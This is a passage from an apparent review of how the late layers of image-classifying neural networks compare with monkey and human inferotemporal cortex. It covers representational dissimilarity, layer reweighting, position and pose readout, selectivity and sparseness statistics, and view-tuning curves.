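One might expect the late layers of a classifier to separate categories more than IT does. To test this, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte made template RDMs for ten categories:

- animate things, faces, human faces, animal faces, bodies, human bodies and animal bodies
- inanimate things, natural objects and artificial objects

They then found the weighted sum of these templates, plus a constant, that best fit each RDM. The categoricality index is the squared correlation between this sum and the RDM, which is the share of the variation in dissimilarity that the ten categories explain. Noise in the brain data lowers the index, so they added noise to AlexNet's responses until its RDMs were as unreliable as those from human IT.

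Human IT had an index of 0.4. Every layer of AlexNet, including the last, had a significantly lower index than IT in either species. The result was similar without the added noise.

The layers do separate categories, but they emphasise different divisions from IT. fc7 separates human from animal faces and artificial from natural objects more strongly than IT does, but it separates animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies less strongly. A low index therefore does not mean that AlexNet is poor at categories in general. The index measures ten broad categories, whereas AlexNet learned 1,000 narrow ones. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte point out that the choice of images also matters. Half are animate and half inanimate, so that division has a large influence on the index.

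Researchers also disagree about how categorical IT is. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* reports recordings from 94 neurons in the anterior IT of two monkeys, made without targeting the face patches. Similarity of shape explained the responses better than category membership did. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reply to evidence of this kind that IT can represent mainly shape and still have a semantic component. That is a fair answer, but the figure of 0.4 comes from one set of images, and a set with fewer faces and bodies might give a lower one.

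### Remixing and reweighting the layers

If AlexNet has the right features in the wrong proportions, it should be possible to correct the proportions. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did this in two steps.

In the first step, which they call remixing, they trained three linear classifiers on the fc7 responses to 884 other images, to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. They used each classifier's output, a single number per image, as a new feature. In human IT, the animate–inanimate feature alone scored 0.25, slightly more than all 4,096 units of fc7. In monkey IT it scored 0.20, well below fc7.

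The second step was reweighting. They gave one weight to each of the eight layers and to each of the three new features, 11 in total, and chose the weights that best reproduced the human IT RDM. This is a simple calculation because squared distances add up. If component *k* has weight w_k, the combined distance is

d²(i, j) = w₁²d₁²(i, j) + w₂²d₂²(i, j) + … + w₁₁²d₁₁²(i, j)

To avoid overfitting, they chose the weights using 88 images, calculated the distances among the other eight, and repeated this until they had the whole RDM.

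The match rose to 0.38 in human IT, which is within the noise ceiling, and to 0.40 in monkey IT. The monkey result is more impressive because the weights came from human data alone. The categoricality index also rose to about the level of IT. The same procedure did not help the older models, whose combined score fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in the monkeys, so the fitting cannot produce an IT-like geometry from just any set of features.

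The score of 0.40 comes from a mixture of all eight layers and three extra features, so it doesn't support choosing a particular layer. It does show that a weighted sum of fc7 units can capture the broad divisions that fc7 itself represents only weakly. Storrs and colleagues got a similar improvement without category labels by reweighting the 100 main directions of variation within each layer to fit human IT. When they tested the result on new images and new people, the share of explainable variance that a whole network accounted for rose from 21% to 48% on average. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* reports that reweighting also improved the match between late layers and people's judgements of similarity, except in layers 14 and 15 of VGG-16, the two just before its final layer.

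Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found too little separation between broad categories in the network to match IT, and they corrected this by adding category features. These results seem to contradict a common criticism of classifiers as models of IT, that they keep too little information besides category. IT neurons also carry information about an object's position, size and pose, which a network trained only to name objects does not need in its output.

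The two criticisms are compatible, however, because a layer can underplay the division between animals and objects and also lose too much information about where an object is. The objects in these images all had the same position and size, so ignoring position and size did not worsen a layer's match to IT. The images did vary in pose and in the particular animal or object they showed, and here there is some evidence that more than category matters. Across the older models and AlexNet's first seven layers, those that better matched the monkeys' dissimilarities within the animate and inanimate groups also tended to separate the two groups better, with a correlation of 0.67.

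### Monkeys and people in two comparisons from 2026

The two columns of the main table rank the layers in almost the same order, which suggests that results from human IT may be a fair guide to monkey IT. Leutenegger (2026), in *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings*, tested whether the ranking of training methods also carries over between species. He trained a small network separately with each of four learning rules, added an untrained copy, and compared the RDM of each network's penultimate layer with the RDMs of human IT and monkey IT, using the 168 MIT sites for the monkey. The two rankings of the five networks were unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of 0.00.

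That is weak evidence of a difference between species. With only five networks, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal would be significant. The people and the monkeys had also seen different images, and the network had learned only ten categories of small pictures. In August 2026 Leutenegger added a correction saying that a software fault had affected two of the five networks in both species, and he advised against using the IT rankings at all. One result that stands is that ResNet-50, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.25 with monkey IT, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the small networks. He fixed one layer for each brain area in advance, so none of these results help show which layer best matches IT.

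The second comparison bears more directly on categoricality. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 categories with as few as two. To make eight classes, they took the three main directions of variation in the responses of an already trained network and split the photographs at the median of each. They then used RDMs to compare the networks with recordings from 258 sites in the IT of two macaques, using 5,000 images, and with fMRI from eight people. In both species, networks trained on as few as eight broad classes matched IT at least as well as the network trained on 1,000 categories. The choice of classes mattered, because networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels did worse than an untrained one.

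This supports the idea that ImageNet's narrow categories give the wrong emphasis, without fitting anything to the brain. It does not test the last layer, because Mehta and Bonner excluded the category scores and used separate images to choose the best of the other seven layers. When they also ran a regression on the human data, the networks with eight classes only approached the level of the 1,000-category network, and it took 32 classes to match it. This would be expected if training on broad categories mainly changes how strongly a network represents each feature, because a regression can correct those strengths itself.

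## Position, size and pose in IT and in network layers

Whether a layer that ignores position and size is a poor model of IT cannot be determined from Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's images. The answer depends on how much information about position and size IT keeps, and earlier researchers expected it to keep little.

### Why IT was expected to discard position

Position, size and pose are category-orthogonal properties, meaning they can change without changing what the object is. Cadieu and colleagues call them "nuisance parameters" and describe IT as selective for an object's identity and tolerant to changes in these properties.

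This expectation rested on a simple mechanism. Suppose a neuron adds up the outputs of several others that respond to the same shape at slightly different places. It will respond to the shape at any of those places, but its firing won't show which one. If each area from V1 to IT repeats this step, receptive fields grow, and neurons become more tolerant of changes in position and less sensitive to position itself. One would then look for an object's position in earlier areas or in the dorsal stream, a second chain of visual areas that neuroscientists have traditionally linked to where things are.

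IT neurons can tolerate changes in an object's position and still carry information about that position. Their firing rates change when the object moves, and downstream neurons could in principle use that change.

### Two neurons that carry both category and position

Suppose neuron 1 fires at 20 + 3c + p spikes per second and neuron 2 fires at 20 − 3c + p, where c is 1 for a face and −1 for a chair, and p is the object's horizontal position in degrees, negative on the left.

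| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 4° left | 19 | 13 | 6 | 32 |
| Face, centre | 23 | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Face, 4° right | 27 | 21 | 6 | 48 |
| Chair, 4° left | 13 | 19 | −6 | 32 |
| Chair, centre | 17 | 23 | −6 | 40 |
| Chair, 4° right | 21 | 27 | −6 | 48 |

Neuron 1 fires less for a face on the left than for a chair on the right, so its rate alone doesn't reveal the category or the position. The difference between the two neurons' rates gives the category regardless of position, and the sum of their rates gives the position of any object. A single downstream neuron could compute either one, because both are weighted sums.

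Neuroscientists call information explicit when a weighted sum can read it out. The pixels of a picture contain all the information IT could have about it, but no weighted sum of pixels can reliably distinguish a face from a chair across positions and backgrounds. The useful comparison between brain areas is therefore how explicit a property is in each.

### Sixteen properties of the same objects

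Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo published this comparison in 2016, and Yamins (2017), in *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation*, presents its results. They used the pictures and the IT and V4 recordings from the same laboratory's 2014 work. From each population they tried to read sixteen properties:

- the object's category, and which member of the category it was (for example, which plane)
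- the horizontal and vertical position of its centre
- its width, height, perimeter, area in the image, bounding-box area and three-dimensional scale
- its aspect ratio, and the length and angle of its longest axis
- its rotation about each of three axes

They trained linear classifiers to predict the category and identity, and linear regressions to predict the quantities. As controls, they applied the same procedure to the raw pixels and to a simple model of V1.

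The IT sites did better than the V4 sites and the V1 model on all sixteen tasks, and V4 did better than the V1 model on most of them. Readout of both position and category improved from V4 to IT. Position readout should have become worse if tolerance came at the expense of sensitivity, and should have stayed level if the ventral stream merely preserved position.

The result reversed with simpler pictures. For patches of striped grating on a plain background, the V1 model gave better estimates of position and orientation than V4 or IT did. A likely reason is that V1 neurons detect contrast directly, and on a plain background the only contrast is at the patch. A photograph has contrast everywhere, so finding the centre of a chair requires first separating the chair from the background, which makes "low-level" a misleading name for position in cluttered scenes.

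Hong and colleagues also had people judge the same properties. The neural readout's accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites, so each doubling added about the same amount. They used this relation to express each population's accuracy as a fraction of human accuracy, on charts that run to 10,000 sites. They had recorded only about 300 sites in V4 and IT combined, so much of that range is extrapolation. The IT population was also better than the earlier stages at predicting which properties people judge well or badly.

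According to Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, these recordings favour the posterior and central parts of IT, where arrays are easier to place. Posterior IT has a crude map of the visual field, so anterior IT might carry less information about position than these sites do. Hong and colleagues also did not record from V1, so comparisons with it rely on a model.

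### Training on categories alone

The network result was less expected than the neural one. Hong and colleagues trained a convolutional network to categorise ImageNet photographs without giving it the objects' positions. At intervals during training, they tested how well linear readouts from the network could estimate properties other than category in the pictures the monkeys had seen. Yamins reports that estimates of horizontal position improved as categorisation did, and estimates of the other properties improved too, although such training usually aims to make the network's answer independent of position.

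Accuracy also rose through the network's six hidden layers, those between the image and the category scores. The top hidden layer, which is the penultimate layer in a classifier, was the most accurate on every task. The same layer was therefore best for naming an object and for estimating its position, size and rotation.

A network can give an object the same category scores in two places and still represent its position in the penultimate layer, because that layer's responses can vary in many directions that do not affect the scores. In the two-neuron example, a face-minus-chair score has weights (1, −1), and moving an object four degrees to the right changes the responses by (4, 4). The score changes by 4 − 4 = 0, but the position can still be read from the two responses together.

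IT carries explicit information about position, size and pose. The penultimate layer can carry it too, but training favors removing it from the last layer. This is a better reason to choose the penultimate layer over the last layer than its place in the network. But the same finding contradicts a common reason for choosing the penultimate layer, which is that it represents the category and little else.

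This result does not settle whether fc6 or fc7 matches IT better. The network was not AlexNet, and the layer with the most accurate position readout need not be the most like IT, because a layer could represent position more precisely than IT does. Readout from a whole layer also reveals little about single units, whose position and size tuning Tripp compared directly with that of IT neurons.

### Separate directions for separate properties

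In the example with two neurons, changing the category moves the responses along one direction, (1, −1), and changing the position moves them along a perpendicular one, (1, 1). Lindsey and Issa call such a representation factorized and distinguish it from an invariant one, in which a property barely affects the responses at all. They measure the two separately:

factorization = 1 − (variance due to the property that lies in the other properties' directions) / (all variance due to the property)

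invariance = 1 − (variance due to the property) / (variance due to all properties)

The "other properties' directions" are those that capture 90% of the variance the other properties cause. In the example, position has a factorization of 1 because none of the variance it causes lies along the category direction. Position accounts for 21.3 of a total variance of 39.3, so its invariance is 0.46. Halving position's effect on each neuron would raise its invariance to 0.77, but its factorization would still be 1 and both readouts would still work perfectly.

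The angle between the directions matters when the data are noisy. In a simulation with ten binary features, Lindsey and Issa reduced the angle between the directions of two features. A linear classifier trained on a few noisy examples became less accurate as the angle shrank, although the features remained separable in principle.

They then analysed the MIT recordings from V4 and IT, which vary an object's identity independently of its position, pose and background. Both factorization and invariance increased from V4 to IT. To test whether factorization matters for recognising objects, they rotated the average responses to the 64 objects into the directions along which responses to a single object varied most. This left the variance within and between objects, and therefore the invariance, unchanged, but a linear classifier became much worse at identifying the object from either area's responses.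 *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* gives similar evidence from V4 recordings with naturalistic pictures, in which the direction that encodes an object's position is perpendicular to those that encode several other features.

Lindsey and Issa also asked which property makes a network resemble the brain. They made 40 versions of each of 100 scenes, changing the object's pose in ten, the background in ten, the lighting in ten and the camera view in ten. Their "pose" combines rotation, position and size, and their camera views are crops of the scene. They ran the 4,000 images through a wide range of networks and compared the networks with 12 sets of neural and behavioural data from monkeys and people.

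| | Effect of training, compared with an untrained ResNet-50 | Relation to the match with brain and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization of all four properties | Increased | Positive |
| Invariance to background and lighting | Usually increased | Positive |
| Invariance to pose and camera view | Usually decreased | None or negative |

The bottom row matters most for the choice of layer. Networks that were more invariant to pose and camera view did not match the brain better, and for IT neurons the match dropped noticeably at high levels of pose invariance. Factorization was still related to the brain match when Lindsey and Issa compared RDMs instead of using regression, and when they included only networks with the ResNet-50 design. Factorization also helped predict a network's match beyond what its categorisation accuracy could explain.

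These are correlations across networks, so they do not show that factorization causes the match. Lindsey and Issa used the penultimate layer for some analyses and averaged the last five layers for others, so they did not compare late layers with one another. Their results do suggest that a layer that keeps information about position and pose in directions that do not interfere with identity should match IT better than a layer that has lost it.

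### Networks trained to estimate position and pose

If the ventral stream carries this much spatial information, a network trained to estimate position might match it as well as one trained to name objects. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. They trained copies of ResNet-50 to estimate different things from the same rendered pictures of 548 objects in 117 categories, then scored how well each copy matched recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT.

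| Training | Outputs | Average score over the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 1 | 0.399 |
| Object category | 117 | 0.412 |
| ImageNet categories, with photographs | 1,000 | 0.430 |

A network trained only to judge distance scored within 0.013 of one trained on 117 categories. Among networks trained on distance, position or rotation, those that did their task better also matched the brain better, the same relation that Yamins and colleagues found for categorisation in 2014. The relation for categorisation is therefore weak evidence that the ventral stream is specialised for categorising objects.

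The two kinds of network score similarly when averaged over four areas, but their scores differ on some IT recordings. On five further sets of IT recordings, the spatially trained networks did significantly worse than the category-trained ones on two and significantly better on one. All three sets used natural images, unlike the rendered images used in training. The networks' responses were very similar until the last few layers, so the similar scores may come largely from early and middle layers, which hardly depend on the training task.

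Regression scores can be similar for brain areas with quite different roles, which is another reason for caution. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports that a linear readout from AlexNet predicted responses in the dorsal stream (r = 0.232) at least as well as in the ventral stream (r = 0.180). On a measure based on sparse components of the responses, which depends on the particular axes each system uses, AlexNet's match was 0.187 for the ventral stream and only 0.058 for the dorsal stream, close to that of an untrained network. Regression scores may therefore also miss differences between networks trained on position and networks trained on category.

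There is also less direct evidence about distance in IT than about position or size. Gunay (2025), in *Decoding Object Depth from the Macaque IT Cortex*, describes depth in IT as relatively unexplored and tries to decode it from IT and from network models, using 465 photographs of single objects. Training networks on distance produces a good match to the ventral stream, but this does not show that IT represents distance as explicitly as position.

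Xie and colleagues also investigated why training on one property helps with others. They trained some networks on pictures in which a second property varied and others on pictures in which it varied little, then tried to read that property from each layer. Networks trained to estimate distance, position or rotation represented category better in their middle layers if their training pictures included many categories. Variation in position usually improved the readout of position in networks trained on something else. It seems that a network has to represent a source of variation to some extent in order to perform its task despite that variation.

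The exception was in the last two layers of the category-trained networks, the penultimate layer and the output, where variation in position worsened the readout of position. In the middle layers, it improved that readout. Hong and colleagues had found the penultimate layer best for position. Both results could hold in one network, because Hong and colleagues compared layers within a network, whereas Xie and colleagues compared the same layer after different training.

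The design of ResNet-50 probably contributes, however. Its penultimate layer averages each filter's responses over the whole grid, so the average hardly changes when an object moves and the responses move with it. In AlexNet and VGG-16, each unit in fc6 has a separate weight for every point on the grid and can respond differently to the same feature in different places. Because the penultimate layers of the two kinds of network perform different operations, a result about position in fc7 may not apply to ResNet-50.

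### Shape, category and the case for the last layer

IT responses also depend on how bulky an object is, as well as on its category, position, size and pose. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* examined how IT responses group 213 objects, all with an overall diameter of two degrees. The broadest division was between bulky objects that fill much of a circle of that diameter, such as faces and balls, and thin ones, such as guitars. An object's area correlated at −0.69 with its place along the main direction of variation in the responses (the sign is arbitrary). Animate things made up about 40% of each group.

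Of the 15 clusters in a finer grouping, about five overlapped significantly with a group of similar shapes, four with a semantic category and three with a simple image property such as contrast. Some clusters overlapped with more than one of these. Faces, for example, belonged to a larger cluster of round things. The clearest exception was four-limbed animals, which clustered together more than the measures of shape could explain.

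These results are evidence against a match between IT and any layer in which category dominates the distances between images. But the shape groups came from an older model of object recognition, so some of the semantic grouping that this model could not explain might still reflect shape. Area and roundness also depend on the particular view of an object, so they are closer to what Hong and colleagues measured than to a stable description of the object's form.

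Some evidence from human cortex favours the last layer. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used two sets of pictures in which shape does not predict category. One set has 32 pictures of animals and other things, with elongated and compact shapes in each group. The other has 54 pictures in six categories, each with the same nine types of shape. People arranged the pictures by shape and by meaning, and Zeman and colleagues compared the resulting RDMs with those from every layer of four networks: a version of AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

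In all four networks, the correlation with category stayed near or below the threshold for significance through most layers, rose in the last few, and peaked in the last layer before the softmax. The anterior part of ventral temporal cortex, a human counterpart of IT, also represented category, and its category information correlated best with the last layer.

Even in the last layer, however, shape did not disappear:

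| Correlation with the last layer, range over four networks | Shape | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Set of 32 pictures | 0.29–0.59 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Set of 54 pictures | 0.32–0.36 | 0.24–0.37 |

The RDM correlation for category could peak in the last layer even if that layer only amplifies category information that the penultimate layer already contains. Such amplification may suit pictures designed to isolate category, but with Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's images the last layer matched human IT much less well than fc7 did. All the objects in both of Zeman and colleagues' sets were also centred and shown from a normal viewing angle, so discarding position, which the monkey recordings show that IT keeps, did not lower the last layer's correlation.

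## Selectivity, sparseness and view tuning in the last three layers

In a study he submitted to a conference in December 2016, Tripp compared single units with IT neurons, whereas readouts and RDMs describe whole layers. He found that none of the last three layers resembles IT in selectivity. The closest match to some IT neurons' tuning to viewing angle was in AlexNet's third-last layer.

### Single units from three layers

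Tripp included the last and third-last layers along with the usual penultimate one for completeness, without predicting that either would do better. He studied single units because a regression score does not show which features of the responses a network gets wrong.

Raman and Hosoya (2020) later took the same approach in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* and described its main weakness. Reproducing a tuning curve is only modest support for a model, because experimenters choose the stimuli and reduce the responses to a few numbers. A clear failure to reproduce one is strong evidence against the model.

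Tripp compared AlexNet and VGG-16 with IT data that he read from published figures. To measure selectivity, he used 806 photographs from the supplementary file of an IT study. These copies were 60 pixels wide, whereas the monkeys had seen versions 125 pixels wide. He cleaned up the borders and backgrounds of the copies and placed them on a larger grey field. To study rotation in depth, he rendered three-dimensional models of a bent wire, a scooter and a human head.

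For selectivity, he used the 674 units with the highest peak responses in each layer, to match the number of neurons in the IT study. These made up about one in six units in the third-last and penultimate layers, but two-thirds of the units in the last layer. For view tuning, he plotted the first ten units in each layer whose peak response was greater than 2.

### How kurtosis measures selectivity and sparseness

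Selectivity describes how one neuron responds to many images, and population sparseness describes how many neurons respond to one image. Both are high when a few responses are much larger than the rest. Tripp and the IT study measured both with excess kurtosis:

kurtosis = [(1/n) Σ(rᵢ − r̄)⁴] / [(1/n) Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]² − 3

The values r₁ to rₙ are one neuron's responses to n images when measuring selectivity, or n neurons' responses to one image when measuring sparseness, and r̄ is their average. The fourth power gives rare, extreme responses a large influence, and subtracting 3 sets the kurtosis of a normal distribution to zero.

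In this small example, six units each respond (1) or do not respond (0) to six images:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
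| **Selectivity** | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | |

Unit 4 responds only to image A, so its average response is 1/6. Its response deviates from that average by 5/6 for image A and by −1/6 for each of the other five images. The average squared deviation is 0.139 and the average fourth power of the deviations is 0.081, so the kurtosis is 0.081 / 0.139² − 3, or 1.2.

The average selectivity is −0.4 and the average sparseness is −1.5. Selectivity is higher because units 4, 5 and 6 rarely respond. If every unit responded to two images and every image drove two units, both averages would be −1.5.

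Now suppose that unit 1 responds ten times as strongly, with 10 in place of each 1. Its selectivity stays the same, because kurtosis does not depend on a distribution's scale. But for images A, D and F, one response is now much larger than the other five, and sparseness rises to 1.13. Average sparseness becomes −0.19, higher than average selectivity. Units that rarely respond therefore raise selectivity, and differences in strength between units raise sparseness.

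### Sparseness exceeds selectivity in IT

*Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* (Lehky, Kiani and colleagues, 2011) provided the benchmark. It analysed the responses of 674 neurons in the anterior IT of two macaques to 806 photographs of faces, bodies, animals, plants and artificial objects. The recordings match the monkey recordings that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used in number of neurons, area and timing, but cover almost nine times as many images.

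| Kurtosis in IT | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 3.50 | 1.88 |
| Sparseness | 12.51 | 9.61 |
| Sparseness, with each neuron's responses divided by their mean | 17.35 | 7.98 |

The difference arises mainly because some IT neurons, like unit 1 in the second version of the example, vary their firing over a much wider range than others. When Lehky and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons with the widest range, sparseness dropped sharply, but removing the most selective 10% had little effect. When they divided each neuron's responses by their standard deviation, which gives all neurons the same range, sparseness fell below selectivity.

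Selectivity was low. On average, a neuron's second-strongest response was 89% as large as its strongest. Lehky and colleagues conclude that each neuron responds to a feature simple enough to appear in several of a few hundred photographs, but that the neurons together respond to a very large number of features. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* likewise summarises evidence that responses in visual cortex are distributed over many neurons and not strongly sparse.

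### The reverse order in both networks

Tripp found that selectivity exceeded sparseness in all three layers of both networks. The networks' sparseness was similar to IT's, but their selectivity was much higher. Some units responded to very few images, like units 4 to 6 in the example, while the rest responded to more images than average. By this test, the last and third-last layers are no better models of IT than the penultimate layer.

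The way he chose the units probably exaggerated the difference. A unit with a few extreme responses has a high peak, so choosing units by their peaks favours highly selective ones. It also makes the chosen units more alike in response strength, and responses in IT are so sparse because neurons differ in strength. Lehky and colleagues kept every neuron they could record reliably, regardless of how it responded. But they could have missed neurons that never fire spontaneously and responded to none of the images shown while the electrode advanced. They expected few such neurons, because the distribution of selectivity showed no sign of a second peak at the high end.

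Noise also lowers selectivity in IT, but the networks have no noise. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of the signal, and makes up a share f of the variance, it multiplies kurtosis by (1 − f)². Noise would have to make up 47% of the variance, even after averaging over about ten presentations of each image, to reduce selectivity by itself from a true value of 12.5, the level of IT's sparseness, to the measured 3.5.

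Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, avoided the selection problem by using all the units in the last seven layers of a 19-layer VGG network. They tested the units on the same 806 images and on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Selectivity still exceeded sparseness in most cases, so neither Tripp's choice of units nor his low-resolution images can fully explain his result.

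However, the order reversed to match IT when Dong and Hu divided each unit's responses by their mean. This division greatly amplifies units that rarely respond. In the first version of the example, it turns the responses of units 4 to 6 into 6 and those of units 1 to 3 into 2, which raises the average sparseness from −1.5 to −0.55. Dong and Hu put more trust in the Pareto tail index, which describes how slowly the largest tenth of the responses tails off. On that index, selectivity exceeded sparseness in most cases with or without the division, while in IT sparseness was higher either way.

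Kurtosis is also an unstable measure. Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, simulated neurons that each responded to only a few of many images. Sparseness exceeded selectivity in most cases, as in IT, but the estimates sometimes varied widely. Selectivity estimates also depend on the number of images. In the VGG network, Dong and Hu found that selectivity in the convolutional layers levelled off only with more than 10,000 images. In the third-last and penultimate layers, it was still rising quickly at that point. The values from 806 images therefore probably underestimate selectivity in the networks, and perhaps in IT too.

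Selectivity tended to rise towards the last convolutional layer, was similar or lower in the third-last and penultimate layers, and was lowest in the last layer. Dong and Hu take this as a sign that the last convolutional layer represents objects and that later layers turn this representation into categories. But high selectivity is not evidence of a match to IT, where selectivity is low. The last layer's low selectivity is not good evidence of a match either, because a category score is a sum over thousands of units with no rectifier after it, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of zero.

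### How many dimensions the responses fill

Dong and Hu also estimated how many independent dimensions the responses of each layer fill. They counted the main directions of variation that explain more variance than the corresponding directions in randomly shuffled responses, then extrapolated to unlimited numbers of units and images. A 2014 study had applied the same method to the IT recordings. Each range gives the results of extrapolating in two different orders:

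| | 806 images | 50,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey IT | 87–105 | – |
| Last convolutional layer | 234–284 | 1,504–1,569 |
| Third-last layer | 75–102 | 336–357 |
| Penultimate layer | 55–74 | 117–125 |

On the images that the monkeys saw, the third-last layer is closest to IT in its number of dimensions, while the penultimate layer has too few and the last convolutional layer has far too many. This is a fairer comparison of the layers than kurtosis because it uses the same images and method throughout. But it is still limited, because the estimates for the network grow several-fold with more varied images, and nobody knows how much the estimate for IT would grow. Two populations with the same number of dimensions can also represent quite different things.

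### Rotating a wire, a scooter and a head

IT neurons usually respond more to some views of an object than to others. Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio (1995) reported the classic measurements in *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*. They trained two macaques for months to recognise bent wires and lumpy, amoeba-like shapes. The monkeys could eventually recognise, from any angle, the objects used for most of the recordings.

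Of 796 neurons that responded to visual stimuli, 61 were tuned to one or two views of a familiar object. Their firing fell off on either side of the best view, roughly following a bell curve. The average standard deviation was 29 degrees for both kinds of object, or a width of about 68 degrees at half the peak height. Five of the 61 responded best to two views 180 degrees apart. Only three of the 796 responded to a particular object equally from every angle.

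Tripp compared these curves with those of his network units:

| Object | Last and penultimate layers | Third-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | Broad curves, usually with several peaks | In AlexNet, several fairly narrow, bell-shaped curves, but with two peaks each |
| Scooter | Mostly broad, with several peaks | Mostly broad, with several peaks |

The narrow curves in AlexNet's third-last layer are the closest match to the view-tuned IT neurons, but the match is limited to one object and one network. The networks had not been trained on a wire like this, so Tripp also tested a scooter, which is an ImageNet category. No layer of either network had narrow curves with one or two peaks for the scooter.

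The comparison is also uneven. Logothetis and colleagues selected 61 neurons whose responses could be fitted with one or two bell curves and were stronger for views near the peak than for any of 60 or more other objects. A neuron with four peaks would probably have failed this test. Tripp's units only had to respond strongly enough. If he had applied the same test to thousands of units, he might have found a similarly small group with narrow tuning in any of the layers. The monkeys had also practised telling these wires from very similar ones, which may have sharpened their neurons' tuning.

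Ten units per layer is a small sample. In the last layer, each unit represents a category, so the first ten units depend on the order of the categories and might not include the scooter category. Tripp averaged neighbouring points on each curve, which makes narrow peaks look slightly wider. This averaging cannot explain why the units have so many peaks, because it tends to merge them.

For rotation in the image plane, Tripp showed curves only from AlexNet's penultimate layer, for pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana. Most had several peaks, again unlike typical IT neurons. But Logothetis and colleagues had tested only 11 neurons in this way. Eight responded differently depending on the object's orientation, with broader tuning than for rotation in depth, and one responded equally at all orientations. These results are some evidence against the penultimate layer, but they don't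 show whether the neighbouring layers match IT any better.

Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, found that IT neurons that respond to fewer shapes are also more narrowly tuned to changes in orientation, size and position. Units in the network's last two layers seem to lack this link, since they are highly selective among photographs but broadly tuned to the angle of view. However, Tripp measured the two properties on units chosen in different ways, so a direct test would have to measure both in the same units.

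### Why the curves have two peaks

Tripp suggested that the paired peaks in the third-last layer might come from the common practice of adding a mirror image of each photograph to the training set. A unit that responds equally to an image and its mirror image would have two peaks for a thin wire, because the wire hides very little of itself and so its outline from behind is nearly the mirror image of its outline from the front. Logothetis and colleagues used this similarity between the two outlines to explain the five IT neurons with peaks 180 degrees apart.

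Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, show that mirrored training images can produce mirror-symmetric tuning but are not necessary for it. They rendered 225 objects from nine angles and made a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) of the nine views of each object. They then swapped the left and right views in a copy of each RDM and correlated the copy with the original. The correlation is high if a layer distinguishes between views but responds similarly to mirror-image views.

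For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the correlation was below 0.1 throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the third-last layer on. To find the cause, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained a smaller network on four sets of pictures:

| Training pictures | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with no added mirror images | Considerable |
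| House-number digits | Very low |
| Digits, half of them mirrored, with the same label as the originals | Considerable |
| Digits, half of them mirrored, with separate labels | Low |

The first row shows that ordinary categories are enough to produce mirror-symmetric tuning, because animals and vehicles have matching left and right sides. The last two rows use the same pictures, so their difference must come from the labels. The tuning appears when the task requires the network to ignore mirror reflection.

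Mirror-symmetric tuning appears at the third-last layer because this is the first layer to combine the whole grid. Training makes the deep convolutional layers respond to a mirrored picture with an approximately mirrored pattern on the grid. If the third-last layer gives matching positions on the left and right similar weights, the original and mirrored patterns produce the same response. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced this layer with a simple average over the grid, the tuning was almost as strong.

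In the newer convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, as in VGG-16, mirror-symmetric tuning peaks at the average-pooling or fully connected layers. A vision transformer did not show this feature. Farzmahdi and colleagues also found more than twice as many single units with mirror-symmetric tuning in the first fully connected layer of a trained network as in untrained ones.

Some IT neurons also have two-peaked curves, so these curves do not rule out the third-last layer as a model of IT. They are less common in IT than in that layer, though, and only 5 of the 61 neurons tuned to views of wires and amoeba-like shapes had them.

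### Heads and the face patches

Both networks resembled IT more closely for heads. Some units preferred the front view, and others preferred profiles and responded similarly to left and right profiles. Tripp found the same two patterns in published recordings from IT's face patches, where the tuning was somewhat narrower.

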